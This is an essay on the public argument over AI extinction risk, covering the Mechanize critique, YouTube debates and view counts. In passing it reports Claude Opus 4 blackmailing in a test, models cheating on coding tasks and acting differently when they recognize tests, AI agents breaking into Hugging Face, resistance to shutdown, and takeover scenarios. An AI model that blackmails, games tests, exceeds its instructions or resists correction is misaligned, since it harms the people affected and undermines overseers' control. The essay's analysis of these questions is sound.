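The fullest written version of the argument is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The founders have a stake in the answer, since they say critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They complain that its chapter on misalignment has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but practically no research on real models.

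They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that somebody can test it without first producing a hostile superintelligence. This standard is reasonable, and much better than Shapiro's.

The book's online appendix offers six pieces of evidence that AI has "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, Grok's antisemitic outburst and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is human. But cheating, flattery, kindness and murder are all human too, so a "human drives" theory is at least as hard to refute as the one they reject. It also isn't very reassuring, because, as one commenter on the essay points out, a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, since that person would have selfish preferences that the rest of us don't share.

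Yudkowsky and Soares discount the good behavior of chatbots because training rewarded it. The Mechanize founders answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could have an ungenerous motive, or even be plotting to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. The example is a good one, but people trust the coworker because they have long experience of coworkers, who share their biology and seldom poison anyone. The two sides disagree about how much the last few years of experience with AI can substitute for that.

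Their best argument is that training a neural network is more like upbringing than evolution. Natural selection can only alter the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. They also think upbringing is fairly predictable, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This weakens the evolution analogy a good deal. But training still selects for behavior, and some children learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning the rule.

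The Mechanize founders also dispute the claim that humanity gets "one try". They argue that there is a wide range between a helpless system and one that could take over the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to switch off but unable to conquer anyone. They argue that AI will pass through this range too, and that developers can fix what goes wrong there. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by comparing AI to dragons, which would burn their owners once mature, however slowly they grew. The Mechanize founders reply that dragons don't exist, so the analogy proves nothing. But their own example is also hypothetical, since it involves generations of genetically engineered superhumans whose makers correct problems along the way.

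The essay calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also says that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the harmless behavior of millions of chatbots is direct evidence against the theory. If evidence counts against a theory, the theory is falsifiable. The charge better fits how Yudkowsky and Soares have defended the theory. According to the essay, they didn't predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then said their views had always allowed for it.

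### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test several parts of the case for existential risk now, or will be able to before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Claim | Would lower concern | Would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces goals nobody intended | Researchers read a model's goals from its internal numbers and correctly predict what it does in new settings | Models that passed every test pursue something else in use |
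| Capable systems resist correction | Stronger models accept shutdown more reliably, even when it costs them their task | Resistance grows with capability, without instructions that invite it |
| Systems can hide their aims | Auditors catch nearly all the deceptive models that colleagues plant for them | Models recognize tests and behave worse when they think nobody is testing |
| Developers can learn from small failures | A repaired fault stays away in stronger models | The same fault returns in a form that is harder to detect |
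| Progress will outrun correction | AI does all the coding for years and research hardly speeds up | Each generation arrives sooner than the last, with less human work |

The results so far are mixed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real, which belongs in the right-hand column. Later Claude models have scored zero on that test, which belongs in the left-hand column unless the models merely recognize the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after the Mechanize essay, which should somewhat raise concern about systems exceeding their instructions. Anyone who counts only the results on one side is making the mistake the skeptics describe.

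Skeptics can hold an unfalsifiable position too. Shapiro asks for hard evidence but dismisses the experiments in which models misbehave as "artificially constructed". A commenter on the Mechanize essay complains that when researchers build a small demonstration to show that a behavior is possible, people reject it because it is a small demonstration. If laboratory results don't count and the only real-world result that would count is a catastrophe, the demand for evidence can't be met before the catastrophe happens.

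Nobody can test the last step, extinction itself, by waiting, because anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived so far. When a reader of the Techdirt article asked whether its author would admit to being wrong if the apocalypse happened, another answered, "No, because we'll be dead by then." Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because, he argues, nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" once a rock was heading directly at the planet (MIRI, 2025). But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path by measuring its position on several nights. Yudkowsky has no comparable calculation for AI, so his comparison assumes the certainty he needs to establish.

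Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against a forecast that gives a rate, but not against a warning with no date or rate. In a 2026 interview, Shapira put the chance of AI doom at 10 percent "even in the next year". Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that he is right about the yearly rate and that there is no danger at all. Her confidence in his figure should fall from 50 to 47 percent after one quiet year, and to about 26 percent after ten. A decade of survival would be real evidence against him, although one year would be very weak evidence.

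Confident denials of AI doom are no easier to test. The skeptic Michael Shermer told Yudkowsky that people are far more likely to die from lightning, bee stings or burning nightwear than from AI. There are records of lightning deaths, but none for a technology that doesn't exist yet, and a similar comparison with nuclear weapons would have looked just as good the day before the first one existed. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* discusses a public debate in June 2023, in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI is an existential threat and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it isn't. A comment on that post observes that both sides relied on rules of thumb. Tegmark said that weapons have become steadily deadlier, and LeCun said that past panics about technology were overblown. Both rules fit the cases they are based on, but none of those cases involved a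 machine smarter than people.

Sayash Kapoor takes a more careful position. The notes to *Sayash Kapoor*, an interview about how seriously to take existential risk, link to an essay titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". That is a good objection to a law that depends on someone's estimate of a 10 percent risk. But an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is zero, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

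### Kilcher and the demand for a concrete harm

Machine learning channels have an audience that can follow a technical answer, which may help them handle testable claims well. Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, fought publicly with critics of AI in June 2022 over present harms rather than extinction. He had trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse, and let it post there. Fortune (2022) reports that after his first bots fooled many readers, he set up nine more, which made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, accused him of experimenting on people without their consent.

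Kilcher replied, in posts that The Gradient reproduces, by asking for an "actual, concrete instance" of harm, or a likely one that older models couldn't also cause. Shapiro demands much the same of doomers, and the demand has the same strength and weakness here. It forces critics to be specific, but nobody was recording what happened to people who read the model's posts, so the lack of a documented victim was weak evidence that there were none. Kilcher's reply also didn't address the complaint about consent, because an experimenter can fail to get consent without hurting anyone.

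The joke also produced a serious result about TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that researchers use to measure how truthfully a model answers. According to *Automated Trolling*, Kilcher's blatantly toxic model scored higher on it than better-known and less offensive ones. Viewers could check this result, and it is a good reason to distrust the test. But Kilcher went on to simply invite viewers to laugh at "AI Ethics people", saying they were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to an old internet prank.

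### The debates on Machine Learning Street Talk

Tim Scarfe's channel, Machine Learning Street Talk, promises the main ideas in the field "with the hype surgically removed", but it advertised its 2025 debate as "explosive" and full of "shocking psychology". The summaries below are based on the channel's descriptions and chapter lists for videos including *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), *Can We Develop Truly Beneficial AI* and *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025).

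| Date | Participants | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2023 | Joscha Bach, Connor Leahy | Whether people can regulate AI worldwide, and whether they share values that developers could align it with |
| 2023 | George Hotz, Connor Leahy | Whether individual sovereignty or coordination protects people better |
| Early 2024 | Beff Jezos, Connor Leahy | Whether growth and competition should have limits |
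| November 11, 2024 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Wolfram | Whether advanced AI would develop dangerous goals |
| June 24, 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus, Dan Hendrycks | Whether growing computing power will bring AGI by 2028 or basic problems of cognition remain unsolved |

Leahy, who runs the start-up Conjecture and expects disaster by default, appears in three of the five debates. Only the last is about a question whose answer will be known by a set date.

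Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Machine Learning Street Talk lists "Should any tech be banned?" about two minutes into the debate proper. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos*, by a viewer who belongs to neither camp, calls the first hour "insufferable" because Jezos dodged direct questions before conceding that perhaps some technologies should be banned. The blogger Zvi, in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, describes him shifting between modest claims and far stronger ones, as some doomers also do, which makes it hard to say what would refute him.

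### Where Yudkowsky and Wolfram stopped answering each other

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, talks with Yudkowsky for four hours and nineteen minutes. The chapter list for the first eighty minutes includes consciousness, brain emulation, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics. The chapter on specifying an AI's goals starts after two hours and fifty minutes.

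*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* is a close account of the conversation by Tahp, a listener who already believed that AI will kill us all. In Tahp's account, Yudkowsky would say that AI will do bad things, and Wolfram would ask what "bad" is. Wolfram also argued that an AI might have a valid conception of physics that is completely alien to ours, while still appearing to us to obey our physics. He didn't add that if the AI's actions look ordinary to us, we can ask in our own terms whether they will kill us. Tahp thinks the two could have agreed early on that people don't want to die and then discussed whether AI would kill them.

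Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility, his idea that there is no faster way to predict some systems than to run them. This matters to both sides, though one commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on it. If the idea applies to advanced AI, it helps Yudkowsky, because developers can't calculate in advance whether a system is safe. But it helps Wolfram if it applies to the world, since even a superintelligence can't then calculate whether a complicated plan will succeed.

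Wolfram and Yudkowsky made progress once Wolfram stopped asking whether a machine can "want" things and talked about what it steers toward. He suggested that small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm could lead to unwanted behavior later, and came to accept that an AI would probably have at least one goal its makers hadn't intended. That is close to the second of the four claims in the case for existential risk. Then he asked whether an arbitrary goal is, on average, lethal, and from then on neither man answered the other's arguments. Wolfram compared possible goals to the shapes of mollusk shells, which vary enormously and each have some place in nature. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly any goal becomes deadly when something intelligent enough pursues it. Near the end, Wolfram told him to firm up his rough calculations. Tahp thought Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to do that.

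Tahp blames Wolfram for most of this but admits to not understanding why an AI would pursue almost any goal hard enough to be lethal. If a sympathetic listener who has read Yudkowsky for years still doesn't understand that step, Wolfram was right to ask for an explanation. The New Savanna blogger was kinder to both men in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), writing that they "find one another by the 4th hour".

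A viewer of this debate could learn which premise the two disagree about. Mockery wouldn't have shown this, because a person mocking an argument doesn't have to say which parts he accepts. One commenter also valued watching Wolfram respond to some of the arguments for the first time instead of reciting old answers. Debate can still mislead, since a fluent speaker can dodge a question for an hour, but it leaves a record. After the Leahy debate, as Zvi recounts, Jezos went back to posting memes and accused Leahy of calling for violence, but anyone could check the transcript and find Leahy explaining that states enforce laws.

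Mockery is much quicker, and viewers can learn something from it in minutes when it comes with a demonstration, as Kilcher's did. Few viewers will watch a four-hour debate to find one disagreement. Those with less time can start the Wolfram debate at 3:34:00, where the channel's 22-minute chapter on AI goals and extinction begins.

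## How AI safety video creators answer the skeptics

AI safety creators also answer skeptics in formats that are less demanding for viewers than a four-hour debate. Some videos list common objections and answer them one after another, while others respond to a named opponent. Opponents can interrupt only in a live debate, so the host there has to address the objection the guest actually holds.

### Ten reasons from 2020

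Robert Miles published the catalogue "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety" in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. He drew on a list by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, a blog post with the same title, prints ten reasons that it credits to Russell. Here they are in shortened form, with a common reply to each:

| Reason | Common reply |
|---|---|
| We will never make AGI | Companies are spending billions on the attempt, and nobody has shown that it must fail |
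| It's too soon to worry | When to start depends on how long alignment takes, which nobody knows |
| It's like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | People are trying to build AGI now, so they should plan for success |
| AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in | Training can produce goals that nobody chose |
| We should give AGI no explicit goals | A system without a written goal can still learn to pursue something |
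| Humans and AI will work in teams | A team needs members who share its goals, which is the unsolved problem |
| We can't control research | Biologists restrained theirs after the 1975 Asilomar meeting |
| You don't understand AI | Some of the worried people are leading AI researchers |
| We can just turn it off | A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent that |
| Talking about risks is bad for business | A disaster would be worse for business |

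Skeptics still use several of these. Carl Brown's "Last-Ditch Off-Button" is the ninth, Jerry Kaplan's comparison with an alien landing resembles the third, and Treasury Secretary Bessent's "We can't pause" is a version of the seventh.

The tenth item on the old list assumes that talk of danger frightens customers away. This is almost the reverse of the marketing argument, which Adam Conover was making by 2023 when he told viewers that companies encourage such talk to distract from bad products. A viewer who knows only the old list has no answer to him. In Shapira's interview *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles says that the people running AI companies think they are building a god and see a double-digit chance that it will drive humanity extinct. If he is right, their warnings are sincere, but he says nothing in the interview that would persuade a viewer who suspects them of pretending.

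The list doesn't cover the distraction argument either, which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The closest item is "It's too soon to worry," but the reply to it is about how long alignment takes and doesn't address that complaint.

A video creator who catalogues objections also chooses which ones to include and how to word them. If the creator names no opponents, nobody can complain of being misquoted. Miles describes his own video as "just addressing a series of bad arguments", and a viewer can't tell from such a video whether better arguments exist.

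Short answers can also seem more complete than they are. The blog had GPT-4 respond to each of Russell's reasons, and its answer to "You don't understand AI" listed Russell, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk as prominent people in the field who were concerned. Bostrom is a philosopher and Musk a businessman, so only Russell's name does much to answer the charge. Yoshua Bengio is a better example. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he responded to objections more than a year after he first warned the public.

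### Replies to a named opponent

Miles says in the same interview that he has shifted a little from technical questions toward what people do about AI, which he thinks may now matter more. The videos he feels motivated to make explain why a claim he keeps hearing is wrong. They fall between a catalogue and a response video, since they answer a claim people make but not necessarily a particular person.

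When a creator names an opponent, viewers can compare the reply with the original. In June 2025, for example, Liron Shapira's channel Doom Debates published a five-minute episode on John Searle's Chinese room. According to the chapter list on the *Doom Debates* page of Metacast, a podcast directory, the episode explains the thought experiment, covers Searle's 1984 argument that computers can't understand, and then argues that the metaphor is misleading. Even a complete refutation of Searle would only remove a bad reason for feeling safe, because his argument is about whether computers understand, not what they can do.

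### The Doom Train

On his debate show, Shapira asks guests for their p(doom) and then looks for the stop where they get off the "Doom Train". The train is the argument that AI will cause human extinction, and each stop is an objection to it. Shapira (2026), in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, says he has cataloged 83 stops. About half are reasons why AI can't kill everybody, such as "AI Can't Surpass Human Intelligence", and the rest are reasons why it won't even if it can, such as "Intelligence Yields Moral Goodness".

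Guests choose which objections to raise and explain them in their own words, so the host can't pick only the ones he finds easy. He can still move past an objection quickly. When Shapira debated the audience at Manifest 2025, a forecasting conference, the chapter titled "Safe AI Development Process" lasted 17 seconds, according to Metacast's chapter times.

Shapira also says that anyone who rides to the end, accepting none of the objections, must believe we're doomed. That doesn't follow, because someone with mild doubts at many stops can end up with a low probability of doom without finding any single objection convincing. People who think extinction talk diverts help from present victims don't need to claim that AI can't or won't kill everybody, so their complaint fits in neither half of his list.

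### A skeptic with a high p(doom)

The creator Asian Dad Energy released "AI Doomerism Is Getting Out of Control" in April 2026 and debated Shapira about two months later. He had worked in software for about 25 years, the last seven at a big technology company that laid him off. He doesn't blame AI directly for the layoff, but suspects his employer cut staff partly to pay for its AI investments.

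He argued that a language model only simulates intelligence. It is an enormous function that predicts the next word, and its memory doesn't change unless someone gives it a prompt. A person floating in a dark, silent tank, by contrast, keeps thinking and planning. He concluded that AI has no initiative and that a human must always supply the goal.

Shapira replied that we should judge AI by its results. An engine that pushes a boulder does physical work whatever is happening inside it, and a program that wins at chess has similarly steered the game toward an outcome. He asked what would happen if someone gave a superintelligence the single prompt "Make me the dictator". His guest answered that the will behind it would still be human. Shapira's reply is sound as an argument about danger, because a system can do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

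Their argument about METR's time horizons was better. Shapira said that as models work for longer on their own, he types fewer prompts, so his own initiative seems to matter less and less. The developer objected that METR's tasks come with instructions detailed enough to be specifications, unlike "build me a machine to take over the universe". He has a good point, since completing a precisely described job doesn't show that an AI could work out which jobs a vague, enormous goal requires. Shapira answered that AI could read his company's code and internal documents and fill in the missing details. That may happen, but METR's graph doesn't show that it will.

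The developer also thought that AI can only produce variations on its training data. Shapira asked him to imagine an AI from 2126, running in a present-day data center, that competes with a software company of 100 people. The developer said he would bet on the AI if the business model was familiar and on the people if it was new. When Shapira asked him for genuine innovations of his own, he named two software patents. Shapira compared these with an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, and asked which would look more original to a judge who didn't know who had produced them.

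The developer replied that an outsider would find it very difficult to tell real innovation from the derivative kind, and that even the inventor might. This weakens his objection considerably, because if nobody can tell the two apart, no achievement by AI can count as evidence against it. He was more specific about initiative, saying he might reconsider if a model's logs showed thoughts arising without any input.

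### Misuse and loss of control

When Shapira asked for his p(doom), the developer put it above 50 percent. He rejects only the story in which AI wakes up and decides to kill us. He finds another story plausible, in which the leaders of a country on the verge of collapse ask their best AI to remove their rivals for good, and it finds a method, perhaps a plague, that destroys everyone. He said he would sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and agreed there was at least a 20 percent chance that somebody would use AI to destroy everything by 2050.

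Shapira suggested that second number and asked the guest to confirm it. The guest gave the estimate above 50 percent himself, but even that is little evidence of his reasons. Shapira mentioned that the writer Robert Wright had recently given him a similar account of how misuse could go wrong but put his own p(doom) below 5 percent.

The plague story also blurs the distinction the developer wanted to make. The leaders in it want to destroy their rivals, not themselves, and the AI solves the problem in a way they would never have accepted, which is misalignment as well as misuse. Shapira noticed the resemblance to his own main scenario, and his guest granted that they might be picturing the same outcome. Neither discussed what this means for prevention. Restricting access to powerful AI would help against people who want a massacre, but it wouldn't protect the leaders in the story, who would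 have access and still get something they didn't ask for. The developer put his hopes in making people more enlightened.

Shapira did worst on present harms. In the April video, the developer had warned that while society debates imagined catastrophes, the real problems of AI will "get conveniently ignored in the shuffle". Shapira read the line aloud and pointed out that the developer had just imagined a catastrophe himself. That is a fair criticism of the developer's consistency, but it doesn't answer his complaint. The developer said that AI could already devastate industrial economies and that he sees its effects on his own children. Shapira explained that his show tries to make it widely known how many smart people think we're doomed, and asked whether the April video's title sent mixed signals. He did not treat the concern as ignorance, but he discussed how it affects his campaign and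 never said who should deal with the harms.

The exchange about motives was just as inconclusive. In the April video, the developer had warned of "scammers and grifters" who sell doom for profit, and Shapira asked him, "Are you calling me a scammer?" He said no but wouldn't say whom he meant. Instead, he complained about well-produced videos that describe exactly how an AI would invent a plague. Species is one channel that tells stories about AI takeovers, but he did not accuse it or any other channel.

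### An optimist who expects superintelligence

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who founded a fitness software company, first debated Shapira in May 2025, and the episode became the most popular of Doom Debates. He returned about a year later and gave his p(doom) as a "bunch of zeros repeating". His position is nearly the opposite of Asian Dad Energy's. He told Shapira that AI will become godlike and that by 2040 it will certainly be able to kill everyone. He said nobody could stop it if it wanted to, but he doesn't believe it would want to.

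The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because that is its goal. Israetel called it absurd that something wiser than any human would stay stuck on a goal that even ChatGPT recognizes as silly. He argued that people can overrule their drives, as when a thirsty traveler doesn't run past a customs officer to reach a drinking fountain, and that a superintelligence would have far more self-control. Shapira answered that being able to reflect on several goals and combine them doesn't determine which combination a mind will settle on. He is right on this point. The traveler overrules his thirst because he also wants to stay alive, so the example shows one goal outweighing another rather than wisdom producing a good goal.

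Israetel also trusted the developers, who train chatbots to be kinder and more patient than most people. Shapira agreed that today's chatbots reason well about morality and do more good than harm, but he compared AI to a car in which the engine and the steering are separate. In his analogy, the engine is a general ability to find ways of reaching goals, and it makes up most of a model's intelligence. The steering, which makes ChatGPT refuse a request, is relatively small. If a programmer accidentally flipped a minus sign in the steering, the car would be just as powerful but would drive somewhere terrible.

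Israetel replied that a superintelligence would notice the error and ask, "Did you mean to do that?" A system clever enough to be dangerous would surely know what its makers had intended, but he and Shapira disagree mainly about whether it would care. Israetel assumes it would, while Shapira points out that caring is part of the steering, which is what has gone wrong. Some evidence supports Shapira's separation of knowledge from steering, since Anthropic could disable a model's refusals for its bioweapons test and still measure what the model knew. But refusals may be easier to remove than the rest of a model's character.

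Israetel also argued that if one wrong sign can take over the system, it is easy to hack and people can stop it, while a system too strong to stop will be too competent to have such an error. Shapira answered that developers might make the mistake before launch and discover it only after the AI had seized resources. A system can be easy to change at first and hard to change later, so both of Israetel's claims can be true at different times.

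### Rival AIs and a law about trade

Shapira had more trouble answering the claim that other AIs would stop a rogue one. Israetel argued that governments and large companies will always have more computing power than criminals, and that their systems will detect attacks and manipulation at scale. Shapira conceded that defense may beat offense on the internet, but suggested that an AI could get around computer security by persuading people. It might, he said, acquire a thousand nuclear weapons by recruiting military pilots through a social media movement. When Israetel doubted this, Shapira said that a superintelligence would see routes that he couldn't, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen sees a checkmate in a position that looks hopeless.

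That is a reply to a weaker argument than the one Israetel made. Carlsen is a good comparison for an AI facing only humans, but Israetel described a game with a Carlsen on each side and more pieces for the defenders.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July provided some evidence for both men's views. Israetel had said that AI companies have "cascading fail-safes" because safety is their job, yet OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. More than half of the agents on the message board joined in, so AIs can't be relied on to police one another. But most of those agents ran on the same model, and Israetel was counting on rival systems from different companies. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion, as he would have expected.

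The two settled one question. Israetel argued that AI would rather trade with people than kill them because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo described. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole chip for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI buys meals at half a chip each, both sides gain.

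Shapira objected that the principle compares trading with not trading and leaves out a third choice, taking the person's land and building a factory on it. Israetel replied that conquest also uses resources, but he accepted that what humans could offer would be "very tiny" by about 2040. Shapira said that left them little to argue about on this point, and Israetel agreed. The debate was useful here because Shapira showed that a familiar economic principle depends on an assumption, and Israetel gave up most of the claim.

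### Why Israetel's number is so low

Shapira found it strange that Israetel had so many separate reasons for doubting that AI poses an existential risk. Having several reasons is fine, but Israetel combined them incorrectly. He gave each a 1 percent chance of being wrong and multiplied those chances, so that three reasons leave a risk of one in a million. This works only if the reasons fail independently. Most of his depend on one assumption, that a superintelligence will calmly pursue its own long-term survival and value knowledge as a means to it. If that assumption has a 1 percent chance of being false, and all three reasons fail when it is, the risk is at least 1 percent, ten thousand times higher.

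Even if the assumption is correct, it may not protect people for long. Israetel expects AI to preserve the Earth because nothing else in the solar system is as complex or as worth studying. Shapira replied that to an AI the planet would be like a hard drive, and that the AI is unlikely to choose what is already there out of everything it could store. Israetel conceded that once an AI had recorded the world almost atom by atom, it could "toast the whole Earth". He doesn't count that as doom, because he thinks most people will have given up their bodies by then to live inside computers.

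Shapira's and Israetel's numbers differ partly because they classify the same events differently. Shapira counts as doom a scenario in which AI keeps people alive as powerless zoo animals. Israetel predicts that AI will study us, improve us and eventually align us to its own values, and that we'll be powerless to stop it. A permanent loss of human control also counts as an existential catastrophe, so Israetel in effect considers one nearly inevitable and looks forward to it. Shapira asked him whether the AI in this utopia would be aligned with human values, but not whether people could change their minds about living in it.

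## How many people the skeptical videos reach and what effect they have

Recorded view counts suggest that many more people watch warnings about extinction than videos that reject them. YouTube shows a running total of views, so earlier counts are available only if someone wrote them down. The table below draws on a saved copy of the page for Brown's Internet of Bugs video, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a review by 80,000 Hours of its first two films for AI in Context, and a later post in which 80,000 Hours updated the figures for both films.

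| Video | Position on extinction risk | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All" (Brown) | Skeptical | About 36,000 | November 5, 2025 |
| "We've Lost Control of AI" (SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI) | Warning | 1.8 million | April 2026 |
| Another creator's video, paid for by ControlAI | Warning | 1.6 million | April 2026 |
| Species on Anthropic's blackmail test | Warning | 10 million | April 2026 |
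| AI in Context on AI 2027 | Warning | 8.9 million, later more than 10 million | December 2025, June 2026 |
| AI in Context on Grok's "MechaHitler" episode | Warning | 2.7 million, later more than 3 million | December 2025, June 2026 |

No reliable dated view counts exist for Adam Conover's essay, Angela Collier's video, Newport's videos or Brown's two replies to SciShow, so a single programmer represents the skeptics, which probably makes them look less popular than they are. Conover says his first video essays drew millions of views and half a million new subscribers, all before he published the one on AI. John Oliver's segment on chatbots drew more than 2.5 million views in under two days, according to Alice's *What thousands of YouTube comments can teach us about AI anxiety*. The segment wasn't about extinction, but it shows that a comedian who criticizes AI can reach as many people as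 a successful safety film.

### Why the counts are not a fair contest

SciShow's episode had 50 times as many views as Brown's video, but it had been out for at least four months, compared with 23 days for Brown's. Brown also had about 86,000 subscribers, while Hank Green's channels have about 32 million combined, according to *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Brown's video got roughly 42 views per 100 subscribers, while SciShow's episode got fewer than 6 per 100 subscribers to Green's channels. The second figure understates SciShow's rate because many of those people subscribe only to Green's other channels.

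An existing audience doesn't fully explain view counts, however. 80,000 Hours started its video program in 2025 and expected its first film, the one on AI 2027, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, a range that includes Brown's 36,000. The film drew millions of views and brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers.

Promotion helped the film reach viewers. 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and kept testing titles and thumbnails after release, which it calls "crucial". View counts partly reflect how well a creator words the title. Drew Spartz told an audience of creators in Berkeley that his Species video about the blackmail test flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The new title was less accurate, but the video went on to reach 10 million views.

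Recommendations seem to matter less than paid placements. Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet", but 80,000 Hours couldn't see a clear effect on the film's views. ControlAI, by contrast, paid for a place on a channel that people already watched.

YouTube's way of counting views also changed in 2025. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, the programmer and YouTuber Jeff Geerling dates a sharp fall in desktop views on many technology channels to about August 10. According to his *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* (Geerling, 2025), YouTube confirmed in September that the fall was related to viewers who use ad blockers. Brown published his video in October, and his count may be too low because programmers are probably more likely than most people to watch on a computer with an ad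 blocker. Even if YouTube missed a third of his views, the true figure would be only 54,000.

View counts are also a poor measure of attention. People spent 1.4 million hours watching the AI 2027 film, or about nine and a half minutes per view. The saved page for Brown's video doesn't give its watch time, but even if every view had lasted 16 minutes, the total would be under 10,000 hours. The film therefore got far more attention than Brown's video, though this compares only two videos. The value of that attention is much less clear. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

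Likes are some evidence of agreement, but they come mostly from people who chose to watch the video. Brown's video had almost 8 likes for every 100 views, compared with about 4 for the AI 2027 film and fewer than 6 for the MechaHitler video. 80,000 Hours quotes a rule of thumb from the chatbot Claude that a rate above 6 percent can indicate a smaller, more dedicated audience. A chatbot's rule of thumb is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If most of Brown's viewers already agreed with him, his video may have persuaded few people despite its high like rate.

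The people best able to correct a video may not watch it. The data scientist who wrote *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* says he usually skips the essays about AI that YouTube often recommends to him, because he understands the subject better than the people who make them.

### How the criticism travels beyond YouTube

People who never watch a skeptical video can still come across its argument on a forum or in the press. Someone posted Brown's first reply to SciShow on a discussion forum, where the most popular comment, with 74 votes, said that even the best language model could never become AGI. The commenter compared expecting otherwise to expecting a car to reach space if its wheels spin fast enough.

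A comment with 30 votes criticized Brown. Like Brown, the commenter disliked SciShow's comparison with the Manhattan Project, but thought Brown had shown only that he disapproved of it. The commenter also did not feel misled by Green's decision to quote the short statement on extinction and leave out the longer one. Another commenter wrote that neither video was great.

Much of the thread was about whether anyone knows how AI works. One person insisted that AI is just software and that scientists understand the weather even though they can't predict it well. Another replied that people understand each part of a network but can't trace why a request for a penguin produces a penguin and not a polar bear. A programmer added that nobody fully understood the thirty-year-old programs they had worked on, either. Few of the comments discussed whether AI might kill everyone, and none of these commenters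 said Brown had changed their mind.

The longer video got an even friendlier reception. The forum user corbin called it "a straightforward dismantling of AI fearmongering videos" and said its position was "fully in line with what we normally post here", but thought Brown focused too much on finding out who paid SciShow and Kurzgesagt. But after the channel Siliconversations answered Brown, corbin looked for that channel's backers too. The exchange made this viewer more curious about funding and prompted little further thought about the risk itself.

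An argument can also change as people pass it on. One forum copy of *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* adds a claim to the title, apparently the poster's own, that "There will be no Skynet" (the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) and that human greed will do far worse damage. Brown's description calls the extinction theory unsupported, but the longer title is a flat prediction, so anyone who reads only that title will come away with more certainty than Brown offered in the description.

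Other people use the videos as a substitute for making an argument. In another forum discussion, someone answered a question about ChatGPT with a link to Conover's essay and the words "Adam explains it." The recipient remembered the essay but declined to watch 25 minutes again, and asked for specific points. They also pointed out that Conover had helped to lead the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which AI was a central issue, and inferred that he couldn't think AI was useless. That doesn't quite follow, because a studio can replace writers with a bad tool. A summary of Conover's argument would have been more useful to both of them than the link.

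Newport's criticism probably reached the most people through a newspaper. He used the phrase "doom trolling" in a New York Times essay, and within the week the personal finance site Moneywise had published an article about it. *What’s ‘doom trolling’* introduced the phrase as new American slang. Someone who reads only the article's headline will learn that AI leaders are "leaning so heavily into messaging that scares Americans", but not about Newport's dilemma over whether they mean it. Video view counts don't include these readers, or the people who learned of Conover's essay from Harrison Dupré's article.

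Teachers may also spread the videos. The university page *For your consideration* recommends Collier's video on AI and also lists her later one on people who try to do physics by chatting with a model, one by Sabine Hossenfelder on fake research, and a video on AI's existential threat. A student who watches them all will hear both sides, while someone who follows YouTube's recommendations may not.

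### What surveys and comments reveal

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Skeptical videos may have contributed to this, but the ranking isn't evidence that they did. People may rank extinction last because they have never heard the argument that AI could cause it, or because losing a job is easier to imagine. They can also rank it last and still be very worried about it, as someone would be who rated job losses nine out of ten and extinction eight.

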